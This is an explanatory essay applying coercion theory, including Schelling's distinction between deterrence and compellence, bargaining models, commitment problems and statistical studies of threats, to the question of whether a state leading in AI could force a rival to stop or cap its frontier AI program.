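# Resolve and capability in coercing a rival state over its AI program

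## What it would mean to coerce a rival over AI

In international relations, coercion is the use of threats or limited force to change what another state chooses to do. Most of the theory grew out of the Cold War, when strategists wanted to know what nuclear weapons could make an opponent do. A newer question is whether a state that leads in artificial intelligence could make a rival give up its own AI program or accept limits on it. Writers on the subject usually have in mind the United States as the leader and China as the rival, and some propose using an AI lead as leverage.

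The definitions below use the example of a leading state that wants a rival to stop training frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable systems developers can build at the time.

### The basic terms

The vocabulary comes largely from the American economist Thomas Schelling. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, distinguishes taking something by brute force from coercing someone into handing it over. The leader uses brute force if it bombs or sabotages the rival's data centers until no training can happen. This takes enough strength to get past the defenses, but no decision from the rival's government. When the leader uses coercion, it threatens harm, or inflicts some and threatens more, and the rival's government decides whether to give way by weighing that harm against what it would lose by doing so.

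Coercion takes two forms, deterrence and compellence. Deterrence is a threat meant to stop a state from doing something it has not yet done. For example, the leader might warn a country with no frontier program that starting one will bring sanctions. Compellence, a term Schelling coined, is a threat or limited force meant to make a state change what it is already doing or give something up. If a rival already trains frontier systems, the leader might announce that it will block the rival's trade until the training stops. An inducement instead promises a benefit in return for compliance, such as advanced chips or access to the leader's own models.

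The same act can be brute force or coercion, depending on its purpose. A strike on one data center may be the start of an effort to destroy them all, or a warning about what will happen to the others if the rival doesn't comply. A ban on chip exports works like brute force if the leader only means to starve the program, since the ban doesn't require the rival to agree to anything. It is coercion if the leader offers to lift the ban once the rival accepts a cap on training.

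Brute force can achieve only what requires no cooperation from the rival. Schelling illustrated this with unarmed combat. A blow can disable a man, but to get him to jail, the captor uses a painful hold to make him walk there. Bombing can destroy a rival's AI hardware, but the rival's government has to do, or at least allow, the rest: admitting inspectors, keeping engineers off forbidden work and not rebuilding the next year. The leader could avoid relying on that government by invading and installing a new one. *Coercion Theory*, Biddle's (2020) introduction for military officers, calls that option demanding, costly and typical only of extreme situations. It is hard to imagine against a nuclear-armed great power.

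Every threat also implies an assurance that the coercer will leave the target alone if it complies. A state that expects to suffer whether or not it complies has no reason to comply.

### Why compellence is usually harder than deterrence

Schelling's reasons start with who has to move first, which he illustrates with two cars in *The Art of Commitment*, a later chapter of the same book. A driver who parks across a road can wait, because the other driver must decide whether to crash. Someone who wants the parked car moved has to drive at it so fast that only the parked driver can still prevent the collision. Similarly, a leader who wants to deter a new AI program can announce the penalty and then do nothing unless the other country starts one. A leader who wants to end an existing program often has to begin sanctions or strikes, pay for them, and keep them going until the rival acts.

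A compellent threat also needs a deadline, while a deterrent threat can stand forever. If there is no date, the target can keep putting off compliance, but a date set too early makes compliance impossible. The pressure must also last until the target can comply. Schelling observed that it makes no sense to run a six-week bombing campaign that will stop only after guerrillas have stayed quiet for six months. A government could order a single training run halted within hours. Winding up a program spread across many companies and laboratories would take far longer, and the leader would have to keep up the pressure the whole time.

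"Stop where you are" is a clearer demand than "go back", which leaves open how far. Schelling allowed an exception for separate, well-defined activities such as U-2 spy flights, where the obvious answer is "none at all". Support for insurgents was a harder case because it involves many overlapping activities that outsiders struggle to observe or attribute. AI training resembles both cases. One enormous training run in a known data center is somewhat like the flights. The research, smaller experiments and stockpiled chips behind it are more like support for insurgents, and the leader would have to specify which of them it wants stopped.

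Assurances are also weaker than under deterrence, where each day without an attack confirms the promise not to attack. A state that says it will stop after the target retreats one mile cannot prove beforehand that it will not demand a second. The difficulty grows when the target must refrain indefinitely, as it would with AI. Schelling thought the coercer in such cases needs a guarantee, a hostage, or the ability to apply the pressure again. But the rival will notice that a leader who can still punish a restart can also punish refusal of a new demand.

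Compliance is also a visible act of submission. A deterred state can save face because nobody can prove that it ever meant to attack. The Soviet Union could not do this in 1962, when it withdrew its missiles from Cuba after an American naval blockade and threats of worse, because it could not plausibly claim that it had been about to remove them anyway. Schelling suggested that a coercer can sometimes reduce the humiliation by making its demands vague or private. That would be awkward for AI, because any limit precise enough for inspectors to check would also show everyone which state gave way.

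Finally, the target has to give up something it already has. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* includes this in a formal model of compellence, in which the coercer demands a share of something the target already owns. A country that has not started a frontier program would give up only the chance to have one, but a rival with a program has laboratories, trained staff, companies and perhaps weapons that depend on the models.

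Compellence is still possible, and a clever coercer can borrow some of the advantages of deterrence. In Schelling's reading, President Kennedy did this with the blockade of Cuba. The Navy took up its positions and waited, and Soviet captains and their government had to choose whether to sail on. An embargo on chips works a little like this, since the state that imposes it can then wait too. But an embargo cannot remove chips the rival already has, just as the blockade by itself could not remove missiles already in Cuba.

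### Resolve and capability

Capability is the damage a state can do, or what it can seize, if a dispute comes to force. Resolve is the losses and risk it will accept rather than give way. *Resolve in International Politics* (2019), the research firm NSI's summary of a talk by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, divides resolve into two parts. The first is situational and consists of what a state would lose by fighting and what it would lose, including reputation, by backing down. The second is dispositional and covers patience, self-control, appetite for risk and concern for honor. Opponents cannot observe resolve directly, so they have to guess at it from other signs.

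The balance of capability (which side can do more damage) and the balance of resolve (which side will accept greater losses and risk over the particular issue) can favor different states. In the Cod Wars, a run of disputes between Iceland and the United Kingdom, capability favored Britain throughout, while resolve favored Iceland. Iceland kept extending the fishing limits around its coast: to 12 nautical miles in 1958, 50 in 1972 and 200 in 1975. Britain sent warships to protect its trawlers, and at the peak it deployed as many as 37 naval ships, according to U.S. Naval Institute Proceedings' *The Cod Wars and Lessons for Maritime Counterinsurgency*. Iceland had no navy, only a coast guard, which cut the trawlers' nets loose. But by the third dispute, fishing brought in 80 to 90 percent of Iceland's export earnings, while the British industry made up about 1 percent of Britain's GDP. Every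 dispute ended on terms that favored Iceland.

Iceland had leverage as well as resolve. It belonged to NATO and hosted an American base at Keflavik that helped the alliance track Soviet submarines. *The 1971–1973 Cod War* (Vasquez and Owsiak, 2025) describes how Iceland threatened to leave the alliance and expel the American forces, after which NATO and the United States pressed Britain to concede. Steinsson's thesis, *Why Did the Cod Wars Occur and Why Did Iceland Win Them*, puts more weight on domestic politics. It argues that British leaders faced weaker pressure at home and so had more room to concede. Neither side seriously considered open war over fishing.

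The Cod Wars show that a stronger state can lose to a weaker one that cares more, but one fishing dispute can't establish how often this happens. It therefore can't support Biddle's broader claim that will and determination usually decide coercive contests. The case also shows that resolve depends on the issue as much as on the state. Britain would not have fought hard for cod, but it would have fought very hard for its own independence. The leader's chances of coercing a rival over AI therefore depend on exactly what it demands.

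### A ladder of demands

"Coerce a rival over AI" could mean at least four different things, listed here from the mildest to the harshest.

1. Share safety information. The rival reports accidents, test results and dangerous findings, and otherwise carries on as before.
2. Accept a mutual cap with inspection. Both states limit the systems they train, and each lets inspectors check.
3. Accept a one-sided cap. The rival stops at a set level while the leader keeps going.
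4. Dismantle the program. The rival closes its frontier laboratories, gives up the specialized computers and does not rebuild.

The United States and China have agreed to a step toward the bottom rung. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the announcement in September 2026; "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as agreeing to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in or by November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Exchanging views is still much less than handing over test results.

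Moving up the ladder means demanding more of the rival, which gives it more to lose and more reason to resist. Sechser's example is Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted islands, a naval base and a revised border to protect Leningrad, and did not believe Finland would dare to refuse so powerful a neighbor. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union went to war to get what it had failed to get by threats.

The rungs also differ in kind. A mutual cap slows the leading state as well as the rival, which gives the rival a reason to accept it. Under a one-sided cap, the leading state's advantage grows every year. If the rival's leaders think AI will decide who holds military power, they may see even a one-sided cap as a survival demand, meaning that accepting it would end their state's independence or their own rule. They would almost certainly see dismantlement that way. Leaders who regard AI as one useful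 industry among several might react quite differently to the same demand. Research on past crises finds that targets resist hardest when compliance threatens their survival, so the same threat could succeed on a low rung and fail on a high one.

The order is only approximate. A secretive government might mind foreign inspectors more than a one-sided cap it expects to evade. Some steps are also easier to reverse than others. A state can stop sharing information in a day. If it has scrapped its computers and scattered its researchers, it would need years to recover and would have less to bargain with in the meantime.

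### What an AI margin could consist of

An AI margin is how far one state's usable AI-based power exceeds a rival's at a given time. The leader may have better models, or more computing power to train larger systems and run more copies of them. It may also be ahead in military and cyber uses, such as planning, targeting, and breaking into networks. If AI speeds up economic growth, the leader will also have more money for weapons, for absorbing the cost of its own sanctions, and for offering inducements.

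Of these, a lead in models is probably the easiest to see and the least directly useful for coercion. Armed forces have to build a model into weapons and plans, and then train people to use them. A cyber unit needs a way into particular networks the rival depends on. Companies have to reorganize before productivity rises. All of that takes time, and the rival's models improve meanwhile. Biddle quotes the coercion scholars Daniel Byman and Matthew Waxman on how a coercer can be far stronger overall and still lack the specific means to influence a given adversary. The Royal Navy had this problem off Iceland, where its ships were poorly suited to close maneuvering against small boats with net cutters.

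The rival also has to believe the threat. States often demonstrate the power to hurt by using some of it, as Schelling noted with regret. With AI-based weapons, a demonstration can weaken the capability it is meant to prove. If the leading state reveals a secret way into its rival's power grid, the rival can close it, but if the state keeps it secret, it has no evidence to back its threat.

Even a large and usable margin may leave the rival able to hit back. Schelling pointed out that opposing strengths can cancel each other but the power to hurt does not, so two states can each be able to devastate the other. Better models alone do not protect the leader from a rival's nuclear missiles. To remove that danger, the leader would need AI that could find and destroy the missiles or stop them in flight, and it would have to trust that AI to protect its own cities.

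One open question is whether any margin, however large, can compel a regime that believes its survival is at stake. The rulers themselves may have everything to lose by yielding, and Schelling thought that in extreme cases only a revolt or an assassination could then produce compliance. A believable threat may not be enough either. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, Saddam Hussein expected the United States to act against him and resisted anyway. Another open question is whether offers work better than threats. An offer spares the rival some of the humiliation of yielding to a threat and can make up for part of what the rival gives up, but the rival still has to believe that the leader will keep providing what it promised once the program is gone.

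## Theory: why superior power may not compel

A target can believe a threat and still refuse, either because complying looks worse than the punishment or because it expects to suffer even if it complies. The small model below shows when strength helps a coercer and when it hurts. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are arbitrary.

### A model of the target's choice

Suppose the coercer demands something worth v to the target. If the target complies, it loses v. It may also lose more later, since a coercer that has won one concession can demand another, or punish the target anyway. Let r be the probability of this further exploitation, as the target sees it, and x its cost. On average, complying costs

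V = v + r·x

If the target refuses, the coercer uses force with probability q. Force does damage c. With probability d it also takes the disputed thing, and then the target loses V on top of the damage. On average, refusing costs q·c + q·d·V. The target complies when refusing would cost at least as much as complying, which simplifies to

q·c ≥ V·(1 − q·d)

Coercion can succeed only if the expected punishment, q·c, is at least as large as the cost of complying, discounted by the chance d that the target would lose what is in dispute anyway. The damage c represents coercion by punishment, which inflicts pain. The probability d represents coercion by denial, which shows the target that resistance cannot protect what is in dispute.

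In the four cases below, the thing demanded is worth 20 and later exploitation would cost 90.

| Case | Chance of later exploitation (r) | Cost of complying (V) | Damage from force (c) | Chance of force (q) | Chance that force takes the thing (d) | Expected punishment | Punishment needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 0.6 | 0 | 36 | 20 | Complies |
| 2 | 0.3 | 47 | 60 | 0.6 | 0 | 36 | 47 | Refuses |
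| 3 | 0.5 | 65 | 80 | 0.7 | 0 | 56 | 65 | Refuses |
| 4 | 0.5 | 65 | 80 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 56 | 38 | Complies |

In case 1, the target fully trusts the coercer to stop after one concession, so it accepts a loss of 20 to avoid an expected loss of 36. In case 2, the threat is the same, but the target sees a 30 percent chance of later exploitation. This adds 27 to the expected loss from complying, bringing it to 47, so the target refuses.

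The coercer in case 3 is stronger. It can do more damage and is more likely to act, which raises the expected punishment from 36 to 56. But its strength also makes the target more afraid of being exploited after it complies. This raises the expected loss from complying to 65, so the target still refuses. It would have complied if its estimate of the chance of exploitation had risen only to 40 percent. Whether extra strength helps therefore depends on how much it also increases the target's fear of exploitation.

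In Case 4, the same coercer has a 60 percent chance of taking the thing by force. A target that refuses now has a 42 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6) of losing it anyway, so resistance protects much less, and the target complies. The target would comply even if the coercer's chance of taking the thing by force were only 20 percent.

Without any chance of denial, the expected punishment cannot exceed the damage the coercer can do, and it is lower if the target doubts that the coercer will act. A threat of punishment therefore fails when complying would cost the target at least as much as that damage. Survival demands are likely to cost this much. If the thing demanded in case 3 were worth 100 to the target instead of 20, complying would cost 145, and the target would refuse even if it were certain to suffer the coercer's 80 points of damage. With the 60 percent chance of denial from case 4, the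 target would comply only if it thought force at least 87 percent likely.

The model is heavily simplified. It treats the target as a single decision-maker, although a concession that does the country little harm may ruin its ruler. It assumes that a coercer that seizes what it demands is as likely to exploit the target afterwards as one that receives it peacefully. It also treats the demand as fixed, although the coercer chooses how much to ask for.

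### What makes force likely

The target estimates the probability of force from what the coercer would gain and lose by acting after a refusal. In Sechser's bargaining model, the coercer's expected value from war is its chance of winning the disputed good minus its own losses from fighting. A stronger coercer is more likely to win and loses less by fighting, so its threats are easier to believe.

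The coercer's stakes may be too low, though. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, a report for the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, Preble and Ruiz (2026) argue that states usually make compellent threats over interests that are less than vital to them. A threat to start a nuclear war over such interests is hard to believe. Haun (2010), in *On Death Ground*, a dissertation on why weak states resist great powers, finds a similar imbalance in conventional conflicts. The great power's interests are limited by definition because the weak state cannot threaten its survival, while the weak state may be fighting to survive.

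The coercer also has to consider retaliation. The target in case 4 complies only if it thinks force is at least 55 percent likely. Suppose this target could devastate the coercer's cities in return, and therefore puts the chance of force at 20 percent. The expected punishment falls to 16, below the 57 now needed, and the target refuses even though the coercer is otherwise as strong as before.

A purely punitive strike leaves the disputed asset in the target's hands, so the coercer takes losses and gains little more than a reputation for carrying out threats. If the coercer can instead seize or destroy the asset (denial), it gets something for its losses, and the target has more reason to expect an attack.

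Great superiority can also make a threat less informative. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) cites the political scientist Dianne Chamberlain's argument that, because the United States since the Cold War has been strong enough to carry out threats with little risk or expense, making one reveals little about how much it cares. Mobilizing at great expense shows that an issue matters to a state, but a state that can order air strikes at little risk may lose interest when the strikes fail to work, and the target may hold out in the hope that it will.

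### The dispute over nuclear superiority

If both sides have a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that could still retaliate after an enemy's best first attack, neither can easily threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose. Strategists' usual answer is brinkmanship, in which a state takes steps, such as putting forces on alert, that raise the risk of war starting through accident or loss of control. The other side can back down or raise the risk further. The side that will tolerate more risk gets its way, unless war breaks out first.

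Scholars disagree about whether a larger or better arsenal helps in such a contest. The American political scientist Robert Jervis argued in "Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter" (1979–80) that superiority matters little once both sides can devastate each other. Preble and Ruiz restate the case in a report with a similar title, arguing that a state needs only enough survivable weapons to inflict unacceptable damage in return, and that anything more provides "only the illusion of leverage".

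Their main evidence is a remark by President Kennedy. On the first day of his deliberations over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, when American nuclear forces were far larger than the Soviet ones, he told his advisers that the Soviets had "enough to blow us up now anyway". Kennedy plainly drew little comfort from superiority. But the remark doesn't show whether American superiority frightened the Soviet leaders, whose fears could have affected the outcome whatever Kennedy felt. The crisis is also a poor test of whether threats alone work, because Kennedy secretly offered to remove American missiles from Turkey in exchange for the removal of the Soviet missiles.

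Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, starts from the same theory of brinkmanship but reaches the opposite conclusion, which he supports with data on past nuclear crises. He agrees that resolve decides these contests, but argues that nuclear superiority strengthens it, because a state that expects to lose less in a nuclear war will run a greater risk of one.

A simple example, again with arbitrary numbers, shows how this would work. Suppose each of two states would lose 10 by backing down, while in a nuclear war the state with the better arsenal would lose 100 and its opponent 200. A state does better to stand firm as long as the risk of war multiplied by its loss from war is less than its loss from backing down. The superior state will therefore accept up to a 10 percent risk of war and its opponent only 5 percent, so the superior state wins. But if the opponent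 cares four times as much about the issue, and would lose 40 by backing down, it will accept up to a 20 percent risk and win despite its weaker arsenal. Even if Kroenig is right about the mechanism, then, high enough stakes can outweigh superiority.

The two camps disagree about whether nuclear war would do more damage to one side than to the other. Kroenig, in a 2018 book that Preble and Ruiz quote, sees "meaningful variation in the expected cost of nuclear war". The political scientist Charles Glaser, whom they also quote, replies that once tens of warheads have hit major cities, the apparent differences between larger and smaller attacks are probably illusory. Standard estimates leave out fire, fallout and the likely collapse of society. If war would destroy both sides, it would be equally bad for each, and only their stakes in the dispute could decide the contest. Superiority would then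 matter only if it let one side's society survive.

Preble and Ruiz also point out that counting warheads is a crude way to measure superiority, since it ignores how good the weapons are and how each side deploys them. This weakens tests of Kroenig's theory more than the theory itself. They see a contradiction in his valuing attacks on enemy weapons while measuring the cost of war in deaths, but the two seem consistent, since a state would reduce its own deaths by destroying the enemy's weapons.

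Sechser's review of Kroenig's book raises a more serious objection. If capability and resolve were the same thing, two states that knew the nuclear balance would also know who would win, and the weaker would give way before any crisis began. If they didn't know the balance, it couldn't shape their decisions. This is a strong argument against any theory in which arsenals alone determine resolve. It has less force if stakes matter too, as Kroenig's own results give some reason to think, because states can then know each other's arsenals and still misjudge how much the other side cares.

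### When a concession shifts future power

The model represented the fear of later exploitation only as a number. Research on commitment problems explains one source of that fear. A commitment problem exists when a bargain fails because one side will later be able, and tempted, to break it. According to Cebul and colleagues, this literature, which includes articles by James Fearon (1995) and Robert Powell (2006), applies the term to deals that would shift the balance of power so much that nobody could enforce them afterwards.

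For example, suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning it in a war, and each would suffer losses worth 20 from the fighting. The target can expect 30 from fighting (50 minus 20), so it should accept any settlement that leaves it at least 30. But suppose the coercer demands the missile force that gives the target its even chance. Without the missiles, the target's chance of winning falls to 30 percent and fighting is worth only 10. The coercer could then demand another 20, and the target would do better to give in than to fight.

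The coercer may sincerely promise not to do this, but the promise has to hold next year and under the next government, when the coercer will have both the opportunity and the motive to break it. No higher authority can make the coercer keep its word. The title of a later conference paper by Fearon, "Bargaining over Objects That Influence Future Bargaining Power", describes this kind of dispute.

A state that gives up a weapons program may be less able to resist its rival's next demand. The same would be true of an AI program, to the extent that future military and economic power depends on it. In most disputes, conceding does not have this effect. When Britain conceded the fishing grounds around Iceland, it lost fish and some jobs, but it was no less able to resist Iceland's next demand.

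The coercer can also face a commitment problem. It may want the program stopped because it fears what the target will do once the program succeeds. The target can promise restraint but, like the coercer, it might not keep its promise once it is stronger. Even if both states prefer a deal to a confrontation, they may be unable to rely on each other to honor it.

A commitment problem can lead to war even if both states know everything about each other, because one of them may want to break the deal later. Better information doesn't solve this, although evidence of moderate aims can help when the cause is one state misjudging the other, as it often is. Cebul and colleagues see a possible way out if the coercer values its reputation for keeping bargains so highly that it would lose more than it gained by breaking this one.

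### Goliath's curse

A target may fear further demands even when a concession would leave the balance of power unchanged, because yielding can reveal that it is weak. Sechser models this as two successive disputes. The coercer cannot tell whether the target is "tough" and would suffer less from a war, or "weak" and would suffer more. The target's response to the first demand gives the coercer some evidence of which type it faces.

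Suppose a coercer and its target dispute another prize worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning a war. A tough target would count the harm of fighting as 10, and a weak one as 20. A weak target can then expect 30 from war, so in a single dispute it would give up as much as 70. But suppose a second dispute may follow, which both sides value today at half as much as the first. If the target gives in now, the coercer will know that it is weak and demand 70 percent of the second prize. If it fights, the coercer will think it is tough and demand only 60 percent. Being mistaken for a tough target is worth 5 points, so the weak target now refuses any demand above 65 and will fight over demands between 65 and 70 that it would have accepted if this were the last dispute.

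*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) uses reputation to explain why threats against much weaker states so often fail. Giving in damages the target's reputation. In principle, the coercer can still get a target that cares about its reputation to agree by demanding less or offering a side payment. But Sechser argues that strong states tend to underestimate the damage and so compensate too little. On this account, a coercer that understood its target better could avoid the failure.

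Cebul and colleagues agree that fear of future demands drives the resistance but think a simpler explanation is enough. Even a target that doesn't hope to impress anybody by fighting may conclude that the coercer will make intolerable demands whether or not it complies. It then gains nothing by complying, and refuses in order to keep the disputed thing for as long as it can. They cite the political scientist Thomas Christensen on the Korean War. When American forces crossed the 38th parallel in October 1950, Mao concluded that war with the United States was inevitable, and he dismissed later American promises of restraint.

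The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the target is protecting its reputation, the coercer can make the concession look less like a surrender or compensate the target for it. If the target expects an attack anyway, neither will do much good, and the coercer has to change the target's beliefs about the coercer's aims.

Cebul and colleagues also give a direct reason why power weakens a state's promise not to make further demands. A more powerful state is more likely to win a future war, so it will be more willing to threaten one again. Power therefore makes its present threat more believable, but also makes the target expect more demands later. Cebul and colleagues don't claim to know which effect is larger, and say it may vary from case to case. The point beyond which extra power does more harm than good is therefore hard to identify in advance.

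Their remedy is a reputation for restraint, which a state earns by keeping the bargains it obtains through threats and making no further demands. Such a reputation suggests that the state's aims are limited. It also gives the state something to lose, because breaking a bargain would make its next target harder to coerce. Their example is Otto von Bismarck, who took no territory from Austria after defeating it and then bound Germany to a series of treaties, which for some decades helped prevent a Franco-Russian alliance against Germany. But such reputations fade, and Bismarck's successors undid much of his work, so a target deciding whether to give up something permanently also has to consider how future leaders might act.

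### The assurance dilemma

In the cases with no chance of denial, the condition for compliance can take another form:

q·c − r·x ≥ v

The target compares the harm it expects if it refuses with the harm it expects after complying. Only the difference gives it a reason to comply, and that difference must at least equal the value of what it would give up.

Between cases 2 and 3, the expected punishment rose by 20 points, but the expected later exploitation rose by 18. The gap between them widened only from 9 to 11, still far short of the 20 needed, so the target had little more reason to comply even though the coercer had become much more dangerous.

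Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this kind of trade-off the assurance dilemma. The steps a coercer takes to make its threat more believable also make its promise not to punish a compliant target less believable. Theorists often assumed that targets would believe this promise, because punishment harms the coercer too and a coercer that already had what it wanted would have no reason to inflict it. Pauly gives three reasons why targets fear they might be punished even if they comply.

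The coercer may make several demands at once and still punish a target that meets only one of them. South Africa in the 1970s and 1980s faced pressure both to join the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and to end apartheid. Its leaders concluded that giving way on nuclear weapons would not end the sanctions, according to *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Pauly's book.

A target may also face several coercers, one of which might attack after another has made a deal. A concession can also make the target more vulnerable. For example, a government that admits to a secret weapons program gives its enemies evidence of past wrongdoing, and inspectors may find more.

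Pauly proposes a remedy for each of these problems. A coercer can attach separate penalties to separate demands, so that partial compliance brings partial relief. It can show that it controls any ally or domestic opponent who might wreck the deal. It can also tell the target privately what it already knows, so that a confession gives away less. The United States and Britain did this with Libya in 2003 by sharing intelligence from a black-market nuclear network that had supplied the country.

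A state can take these steps during a negotiation, whereas a reputation for restraint takes years to build. But the steps deal mainly with punishment over matters already in dispute. They don't remove the commitment problem that arises when the target hands over something it would need to resist the next demand. A president who controls spoilers today also can't guarantee that a successor will.

In Pauly's theory, the promise doesn't have to be certain, because targets accept a larger risk of betrayal when the punishment for refusing is more severe. This matches the model, in which a large enough increase in expected punishment can outweigh some increase in fear. But it also makes the theory harder to test, because without separate evidence of what the target believed, either a success or a failure can fit it. Pauly therefore relies on internal records, including recordings of Saddam Hussein's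 meetings with his advisers.

Pauly counted the threats and assurances in the National Security Strategies that American presidents have published since 1987, and found on average 13 times as many threats as assurances. The count covers only public statements, though, and a government may prefer to give its assurances in private.

### Whether more power weakens the promise

The theories disagree about how much a coercer's power itself causes coercion to fail. In the commitment problem that Cebul and colleagues associate with Fearon and Powell, the danger comes more from the change in power that a deal would cause than from the coercer's existing strength. A dominant coercer might gain little power from one more concession, so this problem could be mild where the imbalance is greatest. For Cebul and colleagues, the target of such a coercer still has plenty to fear, because the coercer could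 already force further concessions whenever it liked.

Pauly puts more weight on how the coercer uses its power. Sending more bombers to the region strengthens the threat, but it also makes the target think an attack is more likely even if it complies. A strong state can reduce this problem by changing its diplomacy, without becoming weaker. Even so, Pauly thinks the United States has trouble coercing weak countries partly because it is so strong.

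Haun doubts that disbelief in promises explains most failures. By his count, great powers succeeded in just over half of the crises since the First World War in which they tried to coerce weak states. He argues that they have largely overcome their commitment problems by acting in coalitions, bringing other great powers into the talks, exchanging small concessions step by step, and making it easier for the target's leaders to defend a concession at home.

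A coalition or an outside guarantor could lower the target's fear of exploitation by making it more awkward for the coercer to return with new demands. Exchanging concessions in stages could also help, by limiting what the target loses if the coercer cheats. But these measures work less well for some demands than others. A state can withdraw troops from a disputed province one district at a time, but if the last step of a disarmament deal removes the target's ability to resist, dividing the earlier steps into smaller ones only postpones the problem. Haun's evidence also covers only disputes in which the target could not threaten the great power's survival, and outside guarantors may be harder to find for a dispute between the two strongest states in the world.

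In *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, Kydd and McManus build a model in which threats are widely useful because they help a state secure better terms, while assurances are necessary only when there would be war without them. In *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, Sechser (2018) argues that states give in more readily when they do not expect future challenges, and finds support for this in data on past threats. A strong coercer may therefore do better if it cannot easily challenge its target again.

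A target's secure second-strike capability has a similar effect. Cebul and colleagues observe that each superpower's implied promise of restraint seemed easy to believe during the Cold War, because exploiting the other would have risked destruction. A target's nuclear weapons therefore make it less likely to expect force if it refuses, but they can also make it less afraid that the coercer will exploit its compliance. This reassurance disappears if the demand, or the coercer's new technology, threatens those weapons.

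### Why stronger states may ask for more

In the simplest version of Sechser's bargaining model, the coercer knows exactly what its target will accept and demands no more than that. Every demand therefore succeeds, however strong or weak the coercer is. Extra power gets the coercer a larger share of the prize.

Coercion can fail when the coercer is unsure how tough its target is. It can make a modest demand that any target would accept, or a larger one that only a weak target would accept. In the earlier example, with a prize worth 100 and even odds in a war, the modest demand is 60 and the larger one is 70. If a war would also cost the coercer 20, it should demand 70 in a single dispute only if it thinks the chance that the target is tough is below 25 percent.

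If the coercer becomes stronger, its chance of winning a war might rise to 60 percent and its own cost of war fall to 5, while the cost rises to 15 for a tough target and 30 for a weak one. The modest demand is then 75 and the larger one 90. The coercer does better by demanding 90 if the chance of facing a tough target is below 43 percent. If every value of that chance is equally likely, the overall probability of failure rises from about 3 percent to about 9 percent. The stronger coercer fails more often but still does better on average, because it loses less from a refusal and gains more from success.

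When a target is known to be determined, coercers expect it to refuse large demands, so they make small ones, and those succeed. A record of many successful threats against determined states might therefore show only that the coercers asked for little.

Haun argues that a great power's near-certainty of victory encourages it to make demands that the target's leaders may not survive accepting, such as giving up homeland territory or changing the government. If they accept, the state may lose its independence, the regime may look weak to domestic opponents planning a revolt, or the leader may lose control of the regime. A target that sees any of these threats will probably resist if it has the means. In the model's terms, the coercer's strength raises both the value of what it demands and the expected punishment.

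A great power that prefers war may also issue an ultimatum that it wants the other state to refuse, because norms against invasion discourage attacking without first seeking a settlement through the United Nations. Haun sees the American demand in late 1990 that Iraq leave Kuwait as such an ultimatum. Sechser counts the same demand as a failed threat, though the United States then drove Iraq out by force.

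States choose which disputes to enter and what to demand, so the crises that historians observe are not a fair sample, a problem known as a selection effect. If strong states fail often, the reason could be that their targets don't trust them. It could also be that strong states demand more, or that they sometimes don't want the target to agree.

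## Statistical studies of threats and crises

Political scientists have compiled lists of past threats and crises to test whether stronger states get their way more often, with conflicting results. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann find that nuclear weapons do not make a state's threats more successful, while Matthew Kroenig finds that the state with more nuclear weapons usually wins. They count different events and define success differently, and both analyses are subject to selection effects.

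### Threats from 1918 to 2001

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) lists 210 occasions when one state explicitly demanded a material change from another and threatened force if it refused. It excludes threats against rebel groups, threats between states already at war, and cases in which the coercer had already seized what it wanted. It includes threats that may have been bluffs or pretexts for war, because the target could not necessarily tell at the time.

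A threat counted as a success if the target met the main substance of the demands, which happened in 87 cases, or 41 percent. Stronger coercers succeeded less often, the opposite of what most people would expect.

| Feature of the threat | Success rate when present | Success rate when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Coercer spends more on its military than the target | 36% of 163 | 60% of 47 |
| Coercer has nuclear weapons and the target has none | 18% of 33 | 46% of 177 |
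| Coercer mobilizes troops or makes another show of force | 50% of 162 | 12.5% of 48 |

These simple comparisons don't show that buying more weapons makes threats fail, because stronger states may pick harder disputes or demand more. The figures for shows of force may have a similar problem. A state that mobilizes may already care enough about the issue to fight, and the target may be responding to that resolve. A government that cared less might get nothing from the same mobilization.

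### Nuclear-armed coercers

Sechser and Fuhrmann used this list to test whether nuclear weapons help a coercer. Their 2013 article, *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, and their 2017 book, *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, both concluded that the weapons don't help. The book's chapter *Standoffs* counts a threat as successful only if the target met all of the demands without the coercer using force to get them. A Soviet threat to Czechoslovakia in 1968 therefore counts as a success under Sechser's earlier test but not under this stricter one. The chapter also counts each coercer separately when several act together, so the 210 threats become 242 pairs of a coercer and a target.

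Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear-armed coercers succeeded 20 percent of the time and other coercers 32 percent. The rate was even lower, 16 percent, for nuclear-armed coercers facing non-nuclear targets. After they adjusted for conventional strength, past conflict between the two states, shows of force and the kind of issue in dispute, the estimated success rates were 29 percent for nuclear states and 41 percent for the rest, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The conclusion held when they counted warheads, and when they treated cases of partial compliance or limited force as successes.

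Their explanation is that nuclear weapons can destroy a disputed territory but are of little use for seizing it, and that the coercer seldom has enough at stake to accept the international backlash from using them.

In a review of the book in *Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020), Kyle Beardsley objected that failing to find an effect does not prove that there is none. That is true, but lack of data is probably not the main problem here. If each pairing counts as independent, the margin of error around the unadjusted gap runs from about 25 points worse for nuclear states to 1 or 2 points better, so a large nuclear advantage in the raw record is unlikely.

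Beardsley's other statistical objection is harder to answer. Ambitious states, and states that have struggled to coerce others, may be more likely to build nuclear weapons. Nuclear states' poor record of coercion could then reflect the kind of states they are, and they might have done even worse without the weapons.

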